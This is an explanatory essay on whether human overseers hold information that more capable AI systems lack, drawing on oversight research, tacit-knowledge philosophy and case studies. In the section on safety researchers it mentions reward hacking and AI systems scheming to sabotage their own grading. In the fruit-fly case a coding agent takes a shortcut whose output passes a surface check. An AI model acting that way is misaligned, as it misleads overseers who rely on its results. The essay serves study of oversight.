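# What Less Capable Human Overseers Know That More Capable AI Systems Do Not

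## What it means to know something a more capable system does not

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person checks, approves or corrects what an AI system does. The overseer might be a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis, an engineer approving a change to a program, or a user who must click "allow" before an assistant deletes files. Sometimes a weaker AI system does the overseeing instead. Oversight becomes harder to justify once the system gives better answers than the overseer would.

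Even then, the overseer may have something to add. The user knows whether the files still matter, and the doctor watched the patient walk in. An overseer has an informational advantage over a cleverer system if they know a fact that bears on the decision and that the system cannot work out from the information it has.

### Capability and information

Capability is what a judge can do with the information they have. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) separate the two by describing a decision as the result of a person or machine processing information. A person and an AI can then disagree because they started with different information or because they processed the same information differently.

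In one experiment, people estimated the prices of 15 houses with help from a model trained on the street, the city, the number of rooms and the floor area. Some participants also saw a photograph of each house, which the model did not have. Working alone, these participants missed the listed price by $200,510 on average, compared with $163,080 for the model. When they adjusted the model's estimates, the average error fell to $148,009. Participants without the photographs reduced it only to $160,095, which was not a statistically significant improvement on the model alone. So people who were worse than the model at estimating prices could still reliably improve its estimates when they had information it lacked. The model was a random forest, a fairly simple method, and the researchers had deliberately withheld photographs that many current systems could use. The experiment therefore demonstrates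 the mechanism but is weak evidence of how often it operates today.

In the other experiment, people and the AI saw the same distorted pictures and had to name the object in each. People got about 30% wrong and the AI about 27%; together they got 25% wrong. The researchers then replaced the AI with a model that had the same error rate on the test pictures but did better on those that people find hard, and the joint error dropped to about 15%. Neither the people nor the AI had any private information, so when a person and an AI together beat the AI alone, that doesn't show that the person knew something the AI did not.

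Two research fields deal with these matters from opposite starting points. Scalable oversight starts from the overseer's weakness. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes techniques by which less capable systems might oversee and control more capable ones. Google DeepMind calls the problem amplified oversight, and its *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for feedback as good as a person would give if they understood every reason the system had for its output and had unlimited time to reflect. In debate, one candidate method, two copies of an AI point out flaws in each other's answers and a human judge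 decides between them. These methods remain mostly experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

Researchers who want to study the problem before broadly superhuman systems exist have to imitate the capability gap. Bowman and colleagues use "sandwiching", in which non-experts try to get reliable answers from a model more capable than they are, and experts grade the outcome. Other experiments hide a text from the judge, or use a weaker language model as the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that these last two are not interchangeable. Hiding the text leaves the judge's reasoning intact, whereas a real gap would probably extend to reasoning and persuasiveness. A weaker model may be unable to follow the argument at all. In all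 of these designs the overseer is the one who lacks something, whereas an overseer with an informational advantage knows something the more capable system does not.

Complementarity, the central idea of the other field, is the result in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write it as a condition on errors,

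$$L_{\text{team}} < \min(L_{\text{human}}, L_{\text{AI}}),$$

where each $L$ is the average error over a set of cases whose true answers have since become known. Nobody can check the condition at the moment of decision, and two poor judges can meet it by being slightly less poor together.

This condition is also hard to meet. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) had found a shortfall of 0.23 standard deviations among mostly older kinds of AI. The studies vary a great deal, and we cannot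 tell from an average whether the people in any one of them had information worth adding.

### Where the advantage comes from

In machine-learning research, an "unobservable" is a fact that affects the outcome but is missing from the model's data. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) collects cases from workplaces where staff can readily see some of these facts.

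Bodily senses and presence are the simplest source of such knowledge. A teacher whose software flags a pupil as struggling can look at the pupil's posture and ask what is wrong. Another source is local knowledge of the particular people, place, equipment and moment. Workers who answer a child-protection hotline hear what the caller says about the family that night, while the model that scores the call has only administrative records.

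Tacit knowledge is skill or judgment that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. For example, an experienced baker can tell by pressing the dough that it needs another ten minutes, but could not write down the rule. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of putting such judgments into words is one reason they never reach a model's data. Privileged access comes from a person's position. People have it to their own aims, and often to more ordinary facts. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer is running, and code written for the newer version would crash the older one.

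Tacit knowledge is the hardest kind to classify as either capability or information. Part of what the baker knows is how this piece of dough feels, which is information a pressure sensor could supply. The rest is a trained sense of what that feel means. A model with the sensor and enough examples might learn that too. If it did not, the baker's remaining advantage would be one of capability.

As an AI improves, an overseer's informational advantage can shrink without disappearing. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the world as a large stock of small clues about the truth. Some are open to the AI, such as records and test results, and others are closed to it, such as some things that can only be seen in person. A more capable AI in this model takes in more of the open clues. Suppose there are 100 clues, 60 of them open, and the overseer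 holds 20 open and 10 closed. If the AI has taken in half the open clues, it will share about 10 with the overseer, who still has 20 that it lacks. If it has taken in all 60, the overseer has 10 that it lacks. (In both cases the overseer already has a third of what the AI has, and Amin and colleagues prove that this share is stable.) After that, more capability cannot reduce the overseer's advantage, but wider access can, for instance through a new sensor.

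The clues in this model are independent of one another once the truth is fixed, so even a very capable system cannot reconstruct a clue it can't see from the ones it can. Real facts, however, usually leave traces. A system that cannot see a stuck valve may infer it from a pressure log. Overseers therefore have an informational advantage only if the system can neither find the fact in the files nor infer it from other evidence.

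### Redundant information

Some of what an overseer knows adds nothing. Garber and colleagues, who use the idea to work out when an AI should let a person switch it off, give it an exact form. Let $S$ be the true state of affairs, $O_{AI}$ what the AI has observed and $O_H$ what the overseer has observed. The overseer's observation is redundant if, given the AI's observation, it says nothing more about the true state:

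$$P(S \mid O_{AI}, O_H) = P(S \mid O_{AI}).$$

If $S$ and the overseer's observation $O_H$ are conditionally independent given the AI's observation $O_{AI}$, then anyone who already had $O_{AI}$ would not change their estimate of $S$ on learning $O_H$.

An overseer who has read a summary of a log that the AI read in full has redundant information about what the log shows. Knowing the colour of the office walls is also redundant if the colour has no bearing on the decision, because the equation holds even though the AI lacks that fact. The user's knowledge of the operating system becomes redundant once the assistant can read the version number from a settings file, even though the user knows as much as before. The definition does not require the overseer to know more than the AI overall. If the AI has a thousand relevant facts and the overseer has one, the overseer's fact still counts as long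 as the AI's facts do not already imply it.

Information can be new and still have no practical value. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure the value of a signal by how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with it. In their illustration, a person loses 100 points for getting caught in the rain without an umbrella and 50 for carrying one on a dry day, so taking the umbrella is the better choice once the chance of rain passes one in three. If looking out of the window raises the person's estimate of that chance from 10% to 25%, the decision stays the same. If it raises the estimate to 50%, the person takes the umbrella and loses 25 fewer points on average.

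Guo and colleagues also use a different baseline. They ask what a signal adds to the other party's *decisions*, while Garber and colleagues ask what it adds to the other party's *observations*. The difference matters whenever an AI uses its data badly. If the AI overlooks a test result in the file, a person who mentions it will improve the outcome, even though the information is redundant by Garber and colleagues' stricter definition. From outside, this looks the same as a person supplying a new fact, which complicates any statistical test for informational advantage.

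### How far a weaker judge should move a stronger one

Suppose an AI estimates a 90% probability that an action is safe, and that it is calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of the actions it rates this way are safe. An overseer inspects the site and reports that the action is unsafe. Such reports are right 70% of the time, whether the action is safe or unsafe, and the overseer's errors are independent of the AI's.

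Among 1,000 such actions, 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe. The overseer will wrongly call 270 of the safe ones unsafe and catch 70 of the unsafe ones, so 270 of the 340 warnings will be about safe actions. A warning should lower our confidence that an action is safe from 90% to 79%, but the action is still probably safe.

Now let the AI be only 60% sure. The same overseer gives 180 false warnings and 280 true ones, so the probability of safety falls to 39% and the decision flips. Or keep the AI at 90% and give the overseer a report that is right 99% of the time, because they can see that a worker is standing under the load. Then there are 9 false warnings to 99 true ones, and the probability of safety is about 8%. The same calculation fills in the other cases:

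| AI's probability that the action is safe | After a warning that is 70% reliable | After one that is 90% reliable | After one that is 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 14% | 1% |
| 90% | 79% | 50% | 8% |
| 99% | 98% | 92% | 50% |

If we go ahead whenever an action is more likely to be safe than not, an overseer's warning changes the decision exactly when the warning's reliability exceeds the AI's confidence that the action is safe. Its confidence in a particular case may be only 60%, even if it is right far more often than the overseer in general. So a less capable overseer can change the decision when the AI is unsure, or when the overseer knows a fact that nearly settles the question by itself.

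An overseer can change more decisions when the stakes are high. If an unsafe action does four times as much harm as a safe one does good, we should go ahead only when the action is more than 80% likely to be safe. A warning from an overseer who is right 70% of the time is then enough to stop an action that the AI rated 90% likely to be safe.

The example depends on the overseer's report being independent of the AI's evidence. If the report came from the same sensor reading the AI used, it would be redundant and the figure would stay at 90%. Two independent sources can together provide much stronger evidence than either alone. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI who each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. A flag from either one raises the chance of disease to 6.5%, and flags from both raise it to 83.1%.

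The example also assumes that the 70% is known. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, prove that when a decision-maker knows how reliable each source is, any non-redundant signal reduces the expected error. When the quality of one signal is uncertain, it is much harder to find a rule for using it that is guaranteed to help if the two sources tend to err in the same direction. Their decision-maker is a person weighing an AI's forecast, but the algebra is the same for an AI weighing a person's forecast. They compared the forecasts of people and language models on several benchmarks and found that the two did tend to err in the same direction.

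People disagree about how much this will matter. Some expect humans to keep holding information that AI systems lack, others expect the systems to acquire it, and others think humans should report the facts they have and leave the verdict to the model. The disagreement depends on five questions: whether humans hold information that a model lacks, whether they use it well when a stronger system is advising them, whether it helps them check AI answers, when an AI should defer to a person who knows less overall, and whether a narrow check can test claims that the overseer cannot judge.

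## The view that people will keep information AI systems lack

Some people expect overseers to keep knowing things that AI systems don't, however capable the systems become. This view depends only on the claims that much of the knowledge a decision needs is scattered among the people closest to it, and that a good part of that knowledge is never put into a form a model can read. Someone can therefore hold it while expecting AI to reason better than people. The main arguments come from economics and philosophy and predate language models by decades.

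### Knowledge of time and place

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek asked whether a central authority could plan an economy as well as many separate people could. He granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge available, but argued that an economy also depends on "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One person might know that a machine is standing idle, or that there is surplus stock to draw on if a delivery fails. A shipper makes a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half empty. Practically everyone, he thought, has some useful knowledge of this kind that others lack, and others can benefit from it only if they leave the decision to that person or get their active cooperation.

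Hayek gave two reasons for not sending all this knowledge to a central authority. First, the authority would have to receive it as statistics, and whoever compiles statistics lumps together things that differ in location, quality and other details. A table might show 400 tonnes of coal in a district when half of it is on the wrong side of a broken bridge. Second, he argued that economic problems arise only because something has changed. Even a highly mechanised factory depends on constant small adjustments, such as using another supplier when one fails. A board that collected all the facts before issuing orders would be too slow, so the decision has to rest with the "man on the spot".

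Hayek thought that the man on the spot needs both local knowledge and a sense of how his decision fits into the wider economy, which prices give him in a very compressed form. When tin becomes scarce, its price goes up and its users economise, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. The equivalent in AI oversight might be an overseer who knows the site and gets a short summary of everything else from the AI.

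These arguments concerned human planners and apply only partly to AI. The point about statistics is weaker against a language model, which can read the individual delivery notes and emails without anyone totalling them first. The point about time holds up better, since no model can read a note that nobody has written yet. But it applies only to overseers who are on the spot. Someone who approves an AI's actions from a distant office, looking at the same log as the AI, has no more local knowledge than it does.

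### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi discussed knowledge that is harder to pass on than the shipper's knowledge of which steamer was half empty. For example, a cyclist can ride well without knowing how they keep their balance, or while being completely wrong about it.

Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two ways of knowing. In focal knowing we attend to a thing directly, and in subsidiary knowing we rely on it while attending to something else. A batter attends to the ball while relying on the feel of the bat, and will miss the ball if he looks at the bat instead. We recognise faces in the same way, by relying on features we could not list. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice, and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

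Polanyi also drew on experiments, including one in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. People soon began to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but they could not correctly identify them when asked. If overseers are like this, a site manager's unease about a plan could be a response to a real problem even when the reason they give is mistaken. An AI system that considered only the stated reason would ignore useful evidence.

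Much professional skill seems to work this way. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but Polanyi thought the list was useless to medical students until they had learned to apply it at the bedside. He accepted that motion studies, which break a skill into movements, can put part of the skill into words and help with training, but he thought they would always be incomplete because the learner still has to find the knack of combining the movements. This supports the claim that experts can't write their whole skill into a model's instructions. It is less clear that it supports a stronger claim, because students do learn to diagnose without complete instructions, and a model that saw enough patients might do the same.

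Much unspoken knowledge is far less mysterious than this. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins calls knowledge "relational" when it is tacit "for no deep reason", as when somebody is keeping a secret or an expert doesn't realise what a newcomer needs to hear. He had studied how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, and he came to think that much of what the builders hadn't explained was relational. He calls bodily skills such as cycling "somatic", and thinks we could spell them out in principle. "Collective" tacit knowledge depends on belonging to a society. He sees no way to spell it out by incremental steps from what we know now, though he allows that some genius may manage it tomorrow. In his example, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but he thinks it can't take over judging how imperfect a loaf may be and still be acceptable.

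All of this knowledge looks alike to a newcomer, because the only way to get it is to spend time with the person who has it. But a few good questions might remove an overseer's advantage if it is relational, while nobody knows what would remove a collective one. People who say the advantage will last indefinitely therefore rely mostly on collective knowledge, which is also the hardest kind to show is permanent. Relational knowledge supports a more modest claim, because people produce more of it every working day and can't hand it over until someone thinks of the right question.

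### How information stays out of a model

The simplest reason a model lacks a fact is that nobody recorded it. For example, two nurses might agree in a corridor to swap patients, and neither records the change. Asking people to record more only partly solves this, because they leave out what they don't realize anyone will need.

The law keeps other facts from AI systems. A court can seal a file, and a lawyer is not allowed to pass on what a client said in confidence. A hospital may have permission to show a patient's notes to its own doctors but not to an outside software company. In these cases the record exists and a model could easily understand it. Making the model more capable would not give it access, but a new contract or a change in the law could quickly do so.

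Some records that an AI system can read are out of date. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova note in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the person identified as the perpetrator in a child-welfare case can change as the case develops, so a model that scores the same family a few weeks apart may use different facts each time. The faster a situation changes, the more the people involved will know that is not yet in the database.

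Finally, only someone present will notice certain facts, such as a smell of burning or a long pause before a caller answers a question. Better sensors and robots may let AI systems notice more of them. For now, the person who notices the pause may not write it down or be able to explain why it worried them.

None of these barriers guarantees that the overseer knows something the model doesn't. The model may still infer the missing fact from something it can see, and the barrier may also keep the overseer from learning it.

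### Call screeners and a faulty risk score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers an unusual chance to see whether people with their own sources of information would correct a predictive model. The researchers studied decisions from 2016 and 2017. The model computed a score from administrative records and had no access to what callers said.

The county's child-welfare hotline receives reports of possible abuse or neglect, and its staff decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20. For every child involved, it predicted whether the authorities would place the child outside the home and whether someone would report the family again. Staff saw the highest of these scores. If any child scored 18 or more for placement, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's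 approval to drop it.

The county later discovered that the tool's live database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for some of its inputs. Most of the scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with what the screeners saw and did. They excluded cases where the screeners had no choice, such as reports that the law required the county to investigate, which left 11,802 reports.

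The screeners took some account of the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but they chose differently. Among reports whose correct score would have made investigation mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The screeners also used their own judgment. Among reports that the tool scored between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the one on the screen for investigation, compared with around 30% of the others. Reports that should have been marked for mandatory investigation were investigated at about the same rate whatever score the screeners saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. The later home visits suggest that these were good decisions. Of the reports in the 11–15 range that screeners sent for investigation, social workers opened a case for more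 than half of those the tool had scored too low and for 15% of the rest.

The screeners were less good at catching scores that were too high. Only among the highest scores did they clearly investigate overrated reports less often. They investigated 66% of all the reports labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. (Some of those 57% may have deserved an investigation anyway, so we can't count them all as errors.)

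The screeners had information that the tool lacked. They had heard the call, and they had access to the county's data system, which still held the correct records while the tool's queries returned zeros. The tool displayed a number with no explanation, so a screener could not have spotted the fault by looking at its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the original information was a key reason for the result.

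This makes the study weaker evidence for lasting human knowledge than it first appears. De-Arteaga and colleagues judged the screeners mainly by whether their decisions tracked the correct score, and the model calculates that score entirely from administrative records. A screener who ignored the caller and looked up the family's history could have done well by this measure. So the study is good evidence that people with their own access to the facts can compensate for a broken machine, but it can't show whether the calls contained anything a working machine would have missed. The home visits are a more independent check, but social workers visited only the families that screeners had sent on, so the visits can't show what the screeners missed.

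The study was also retrospective. It did not randomly assign screeners to see right or wrong scores, and it could not isolate why they resisted the wrong ones. The screeners had learned to make these decisions without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job with one would do as well.

### Scientists supervising agents

The Allegheny County tool produced one number per report. An AI agent plans a task and carries it out in many steps, so its supervisor has far more to check. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks.

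One task used video of fruit flies near a small light. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and off. Its answers fell within the permitted margin of error, so it would have passed a check of the output alone. When the team reviewed its working, they found that it had used a single fly, whose speed happened to be close to the average, to represent the whole group. The laboratory's rule is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across flies, because otherwise the variation between animals is lost.

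In another task the agent had to work out when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, checked this with a simple graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in opposition, something has gone wrong. The check is quick and doesn't require reading any code, but it can miss errors. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame. The legs still alternate on the graph, but each label may describe the wrong moment.

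It's hard to say how much of this is an informational advantage. Anyone in the laboratory could have written down the rule about averaging in one sentence, so it is relational knowledge in Collins's sense. A capable model may well have known the rule and failed to apply it. To an observer, an agent that lacked the rule looks much like one that knew it and took a shortcut.

The laboratory's arguments about prompts are more useful here because they concern the difficulty of handing knowledge over. The team gave the agent either a minimal prompt, with just the goal, the data and the desired output, or a maximal one that also spelled out intermediate steps and file conventions. In one small trial, the agent did a little worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt might "smuggle a solution" into a test of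 the agent's ability. Passi and Singh argue more generally that an agent with too little guidance fills the gaps with its own assumptions, while writing down every important detail takes so much effort that there is little point in delegating. This is probably the best practical argument for a lasting human advantage, because it applies even to knowledge that people could state clearly.

Overseers also need more than the right knowledge. Passi and Singh argue that to supervise an agent, people need to understand what it can and can't do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to step in before it does damage. They cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. An expert might immediately recognise a bad step in a log like that, but only if they reached it.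 More reliable agents can be harder to supervise, because people become complacent.

Passi and Singh conclude that agents will always need human oversight because failure is a normal part of how agents work. The fieldwork is too limited to support that conclusion, since it describes a handful of episodes in one laboratory and doesn't count the errors the scientists missed.

### Why some safety researchers expect human strengths to last

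Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), ask whether people will still be useful as overseers once AI raters, which are AI systems that grade other AI systems' output, do the job better. The researchers, who worked at Google DeepMind, had found that people could improve on an AI's fact-checking when the AI was unsure. They expect something similar in future, partly because AI abilities are "jagged", meaning a system can be better than people in a field overall and still do unexpectedly badly on particular problems. A mixed team of people and AI raters may also be harder to fool. A system in training can learn to exploit its grader's weaknesses, which researchers call reward hacking, and a trick that works on an AI rater may not work on a person. Jain and colleagues add that AI systems will have to consult people about what people want in completely new situations.

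They also argue that AI systems may learn to scheme and could then sabotage the grading itself. People scheme too, but we have much more experience of deciding whom to trust with critical decisions and of guarding against those who abuse that trust. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues make the related point that AI systems can solve expert-level problems yet fail in unintuitive ways, and that social norms and institutions do not constrain them.

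These are good reasons to keep people involved, but most of them would hold even if AI systems knew everything we know. One is that a jagged system has gaps in its capability. Another is that a trusted person can be worth having even if all their information is redundant, because an untrustworthy AI would have to get past someone who isn't on its side. About knowledge itself, Jain and colleagues say only that people might keep some that complements the AI's.

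Technology companies already use AI to oversee AI in many cases, as Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) reported. In August 2026, according to Goodtech's *Laisser l'IA contrôler l'IA est une illusion selon des ex-Googlers* (2026), former Google researchers founded Sampura Research, a London nonprofit that aims to rely more on human strengths by building hybrid judges. A judge is any person, AI or combination of the two that assesses whether an AI has behaved correctly and as people intended. Sampura has $7 million for its first year from the funder Coefficient Giving, which has pledged another $4 million. It plans to spend its first six months on better judges and a public leaderboard to compare them, and then to work on getting them into the training and monitoring of frontier models.

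Sampura's founders broadly agree that AI will overtake people on most tasks, but they think people will have complementary strengths for many years and that AI developers are making too little use of those strengths now. They also argue that trusted people add a layer of defence whose failures are uncorrelated with the AI's. They acknowledge that many researchers use language models in place of human judges, partly to save money and partly because those researchers expect people to matter less as AI overtakes them.

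One reader who replied to the announcement thought that any workable form of scalable oversight would need complementarity, but doubted several parts of the plan. The reader pointed out that the whole field already aims to extend human oversight and that researchers use language models as stand-ins because real people are slow and expensive, and asked whether Sampura was simply accepting the delay and expense. A leaderboard hard enough to expose the weaknesses of frontier systems would seem to need a lot of manual work, as well as agreed answers on matters where reasonable people disagree, such as cultural bias or dependence on AI companions. And if Sampura improves its judges by optimizing for a score, the score may be a poor description of what people want. The reader also wondered how methods that work equally well for improving capabilities would give safety any particular advantage.

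These doubts are mostly about measurement and leave open how long human strengths will last, but existing evidence gives some reason for caution about that too. Byun and Wilder found that people and language models tend to err in the same direction, which counts against the idea of an uncorrelated defence, at least in forecasting. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a preprint by Jain, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items. However, the participants were recruited online to answer benchmark questions, so they had little opportunity to use knowledge of their own workplaces or surroundings.

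## The view that AI systems will acquire this information

Those who expect the overseer's advantage to shrink argue that the barriers keeping facts from a model are mostly practical, so people can remove them. An overseer usually knows something the model doesn't because they were present, had permission to open a file, or spent years doing the job. A model can get much the same access through cameras and robots, connections to an organisation's records, and recordings of experts at work.

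*Robot-Use Agents*, an essay hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applies this argument to the physical world. People are discovering that they can give AI agents access to any digital tool, and the same may soon be true of any robot or internet-connected device. The essay acknowledges that agents are slow between commands and may be less reliable than established robotic systems, which matters most where mistakes are dangerous. It suggests that these limits can probably be overcome.

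In Amin and colleagues' terms, each new connection opens some clues that were closed to the AI. The argument holds even if some human advantages remain, as long as they are too rare or too minor to justify the cost of a human overseer. It is weakest for people's knowledge of their own aims, which cameras can't record, though a model may learn to predict many of their judgments.

### Seeing what the camera shows

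Even a model that could see the photographs in Hemmer and colleagues' house-price experiment might overlook the relevant detail. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and picture questions that most people should find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

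The Google researchers wrote the questions in families of four close variants. Each family started from a question that was simple to explain, needed no expertise, and would make a leading model look absurd if it failed. At least one of five models on the market in mid-2026 also had to get that question wrong at least once in four attempts.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and close variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Rare mistakes are enough to cause a drop like this. If a system is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The consistent score matters more for a system that has to watch a building site all day.

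Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text. Models probably fail less often on easy tasks in general than on these questions, because the researchers kept only questions that a model had already answered incorrectly.

Other tests suggest that different models miss the same things. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 wrong answers about images by cause. In 53% of them the model had misread something visible, and in 41% it had failed to infer something the picture implied, such as what a person intended to do. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed 461 of 2,876 items in all three runs. That count excludes the newer GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers added later. A second model may therefore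 be a poor check on what the first says is in a picture, and a person who looks at it can still help.

That person has no informational advantage in Garber and colleagues' sense, though, because the picture given to the model already contains the fact. The person's advantage is in capability, so better models could remove it without new access to information. Something similar has already happened with text. Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, which asks questions about everyday situations. The SimpleBench team used to state on its website that these people beat every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but has since crossed out that claim.

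### Robots in kitchens and car plants

The argument from access also depends on robots, because a camera on the wall can't open a cupboard or feel behind a pipe. In tests that Anthropic had described by August 2026, language models mostly failed at controlling a robot's joints directly, but did better when they supervised an already trained controller.

By November the best models could do much more. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had models control a simulated humanoid with a head camera and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts across ten tasks. It made no mistakes on an abacus or a toy piano, and every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts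 at loading a dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

Physical robots are improving quickly too. The robotics company XDOF has language models operate a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in the two months between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks across five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

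Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, but DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line was running, so it's hard to know how reliable that figure is. The model was less reliable on less orderly tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives its success rate as 75% for taking down a hanging cup and 52% for brushing rubbish into a dustpan, though its predecessor had never managed the dustpan task.

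Almost all of this evidence concerns vision and movement. The image questions and the simulated humanoid don't test smell or hearing, and barely test touch. A production line is also much more predictable than a hospital ward or a family's home. The bigger omission may be that these tests score whether the system reaches a goal it was given, while an overseer on site often contributes by noticing something nobody asked about, such as a colleague who looks unwell. A perfect score for loading dishwashers wouldn't show whether a robot would notice such things.

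### Recorded skill and undocumented context

A machine can pick up some tacit knowledge from recordings of people at work. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges explains how companies train robots for them. A person performs the task hundreds of times by operating the robot remotely, and a model learns from the recordings. The designer had expected tasks such as inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but robots at the company Physical Intelligence learned them from vision alone, with enough demonstrations.

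This is good evidence that the skills Collins calls somatic can pass to a machine without anyone putting them into words. But it covers only skills that people repeat often enough to record, and a veteran engineer may have seen a certain kind of failure only twice. Other know-how takes one sentence to pass on. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which a model recognised a cooking pot but couldn't lift it properly until someone added a hint to hold it by the handles.

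Software development is a useful test of local knowledge because models can already read the code. If access to records were enough, experienced programmers should have little to add. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran in early 2025 with 16 programmers who had worked for years on large public software projects. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI tools on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

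Becker and colleagues thought undocumented context was one of several likely causes. For example, the programmers knew that an odd-looking line of code had to stay because older software depended on it, and the tools lacked that information. AI also slowed the programmers down more on the tasks they knew best. But the tools of the time were unreliable in other ways, and the programmers were too optimistic about when to use them, so we can't say how much of the 19% slowdown came from missing knowledge.

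METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both estimates were uncertain enough that there may have been no effect. Many programmers also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the true saving was probably larger. These results suggest that the tools no longer slowed programmers down, but they don't show that the tools had acquired the missing context, because programmers can also save time by supplying it in a short instruction.

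Another METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), comes closer to that question. METR asked maintainers of software projects to review changes that AI agents had written between 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the automated tests. Some of the rejected code did not fit the project's standards, which are a kind of local knowledge. Some of it didn't work, and the agents could not revise it after feedback, as a new employee could. Agents have improved a great deal since, so the rejected share is probably lower now.

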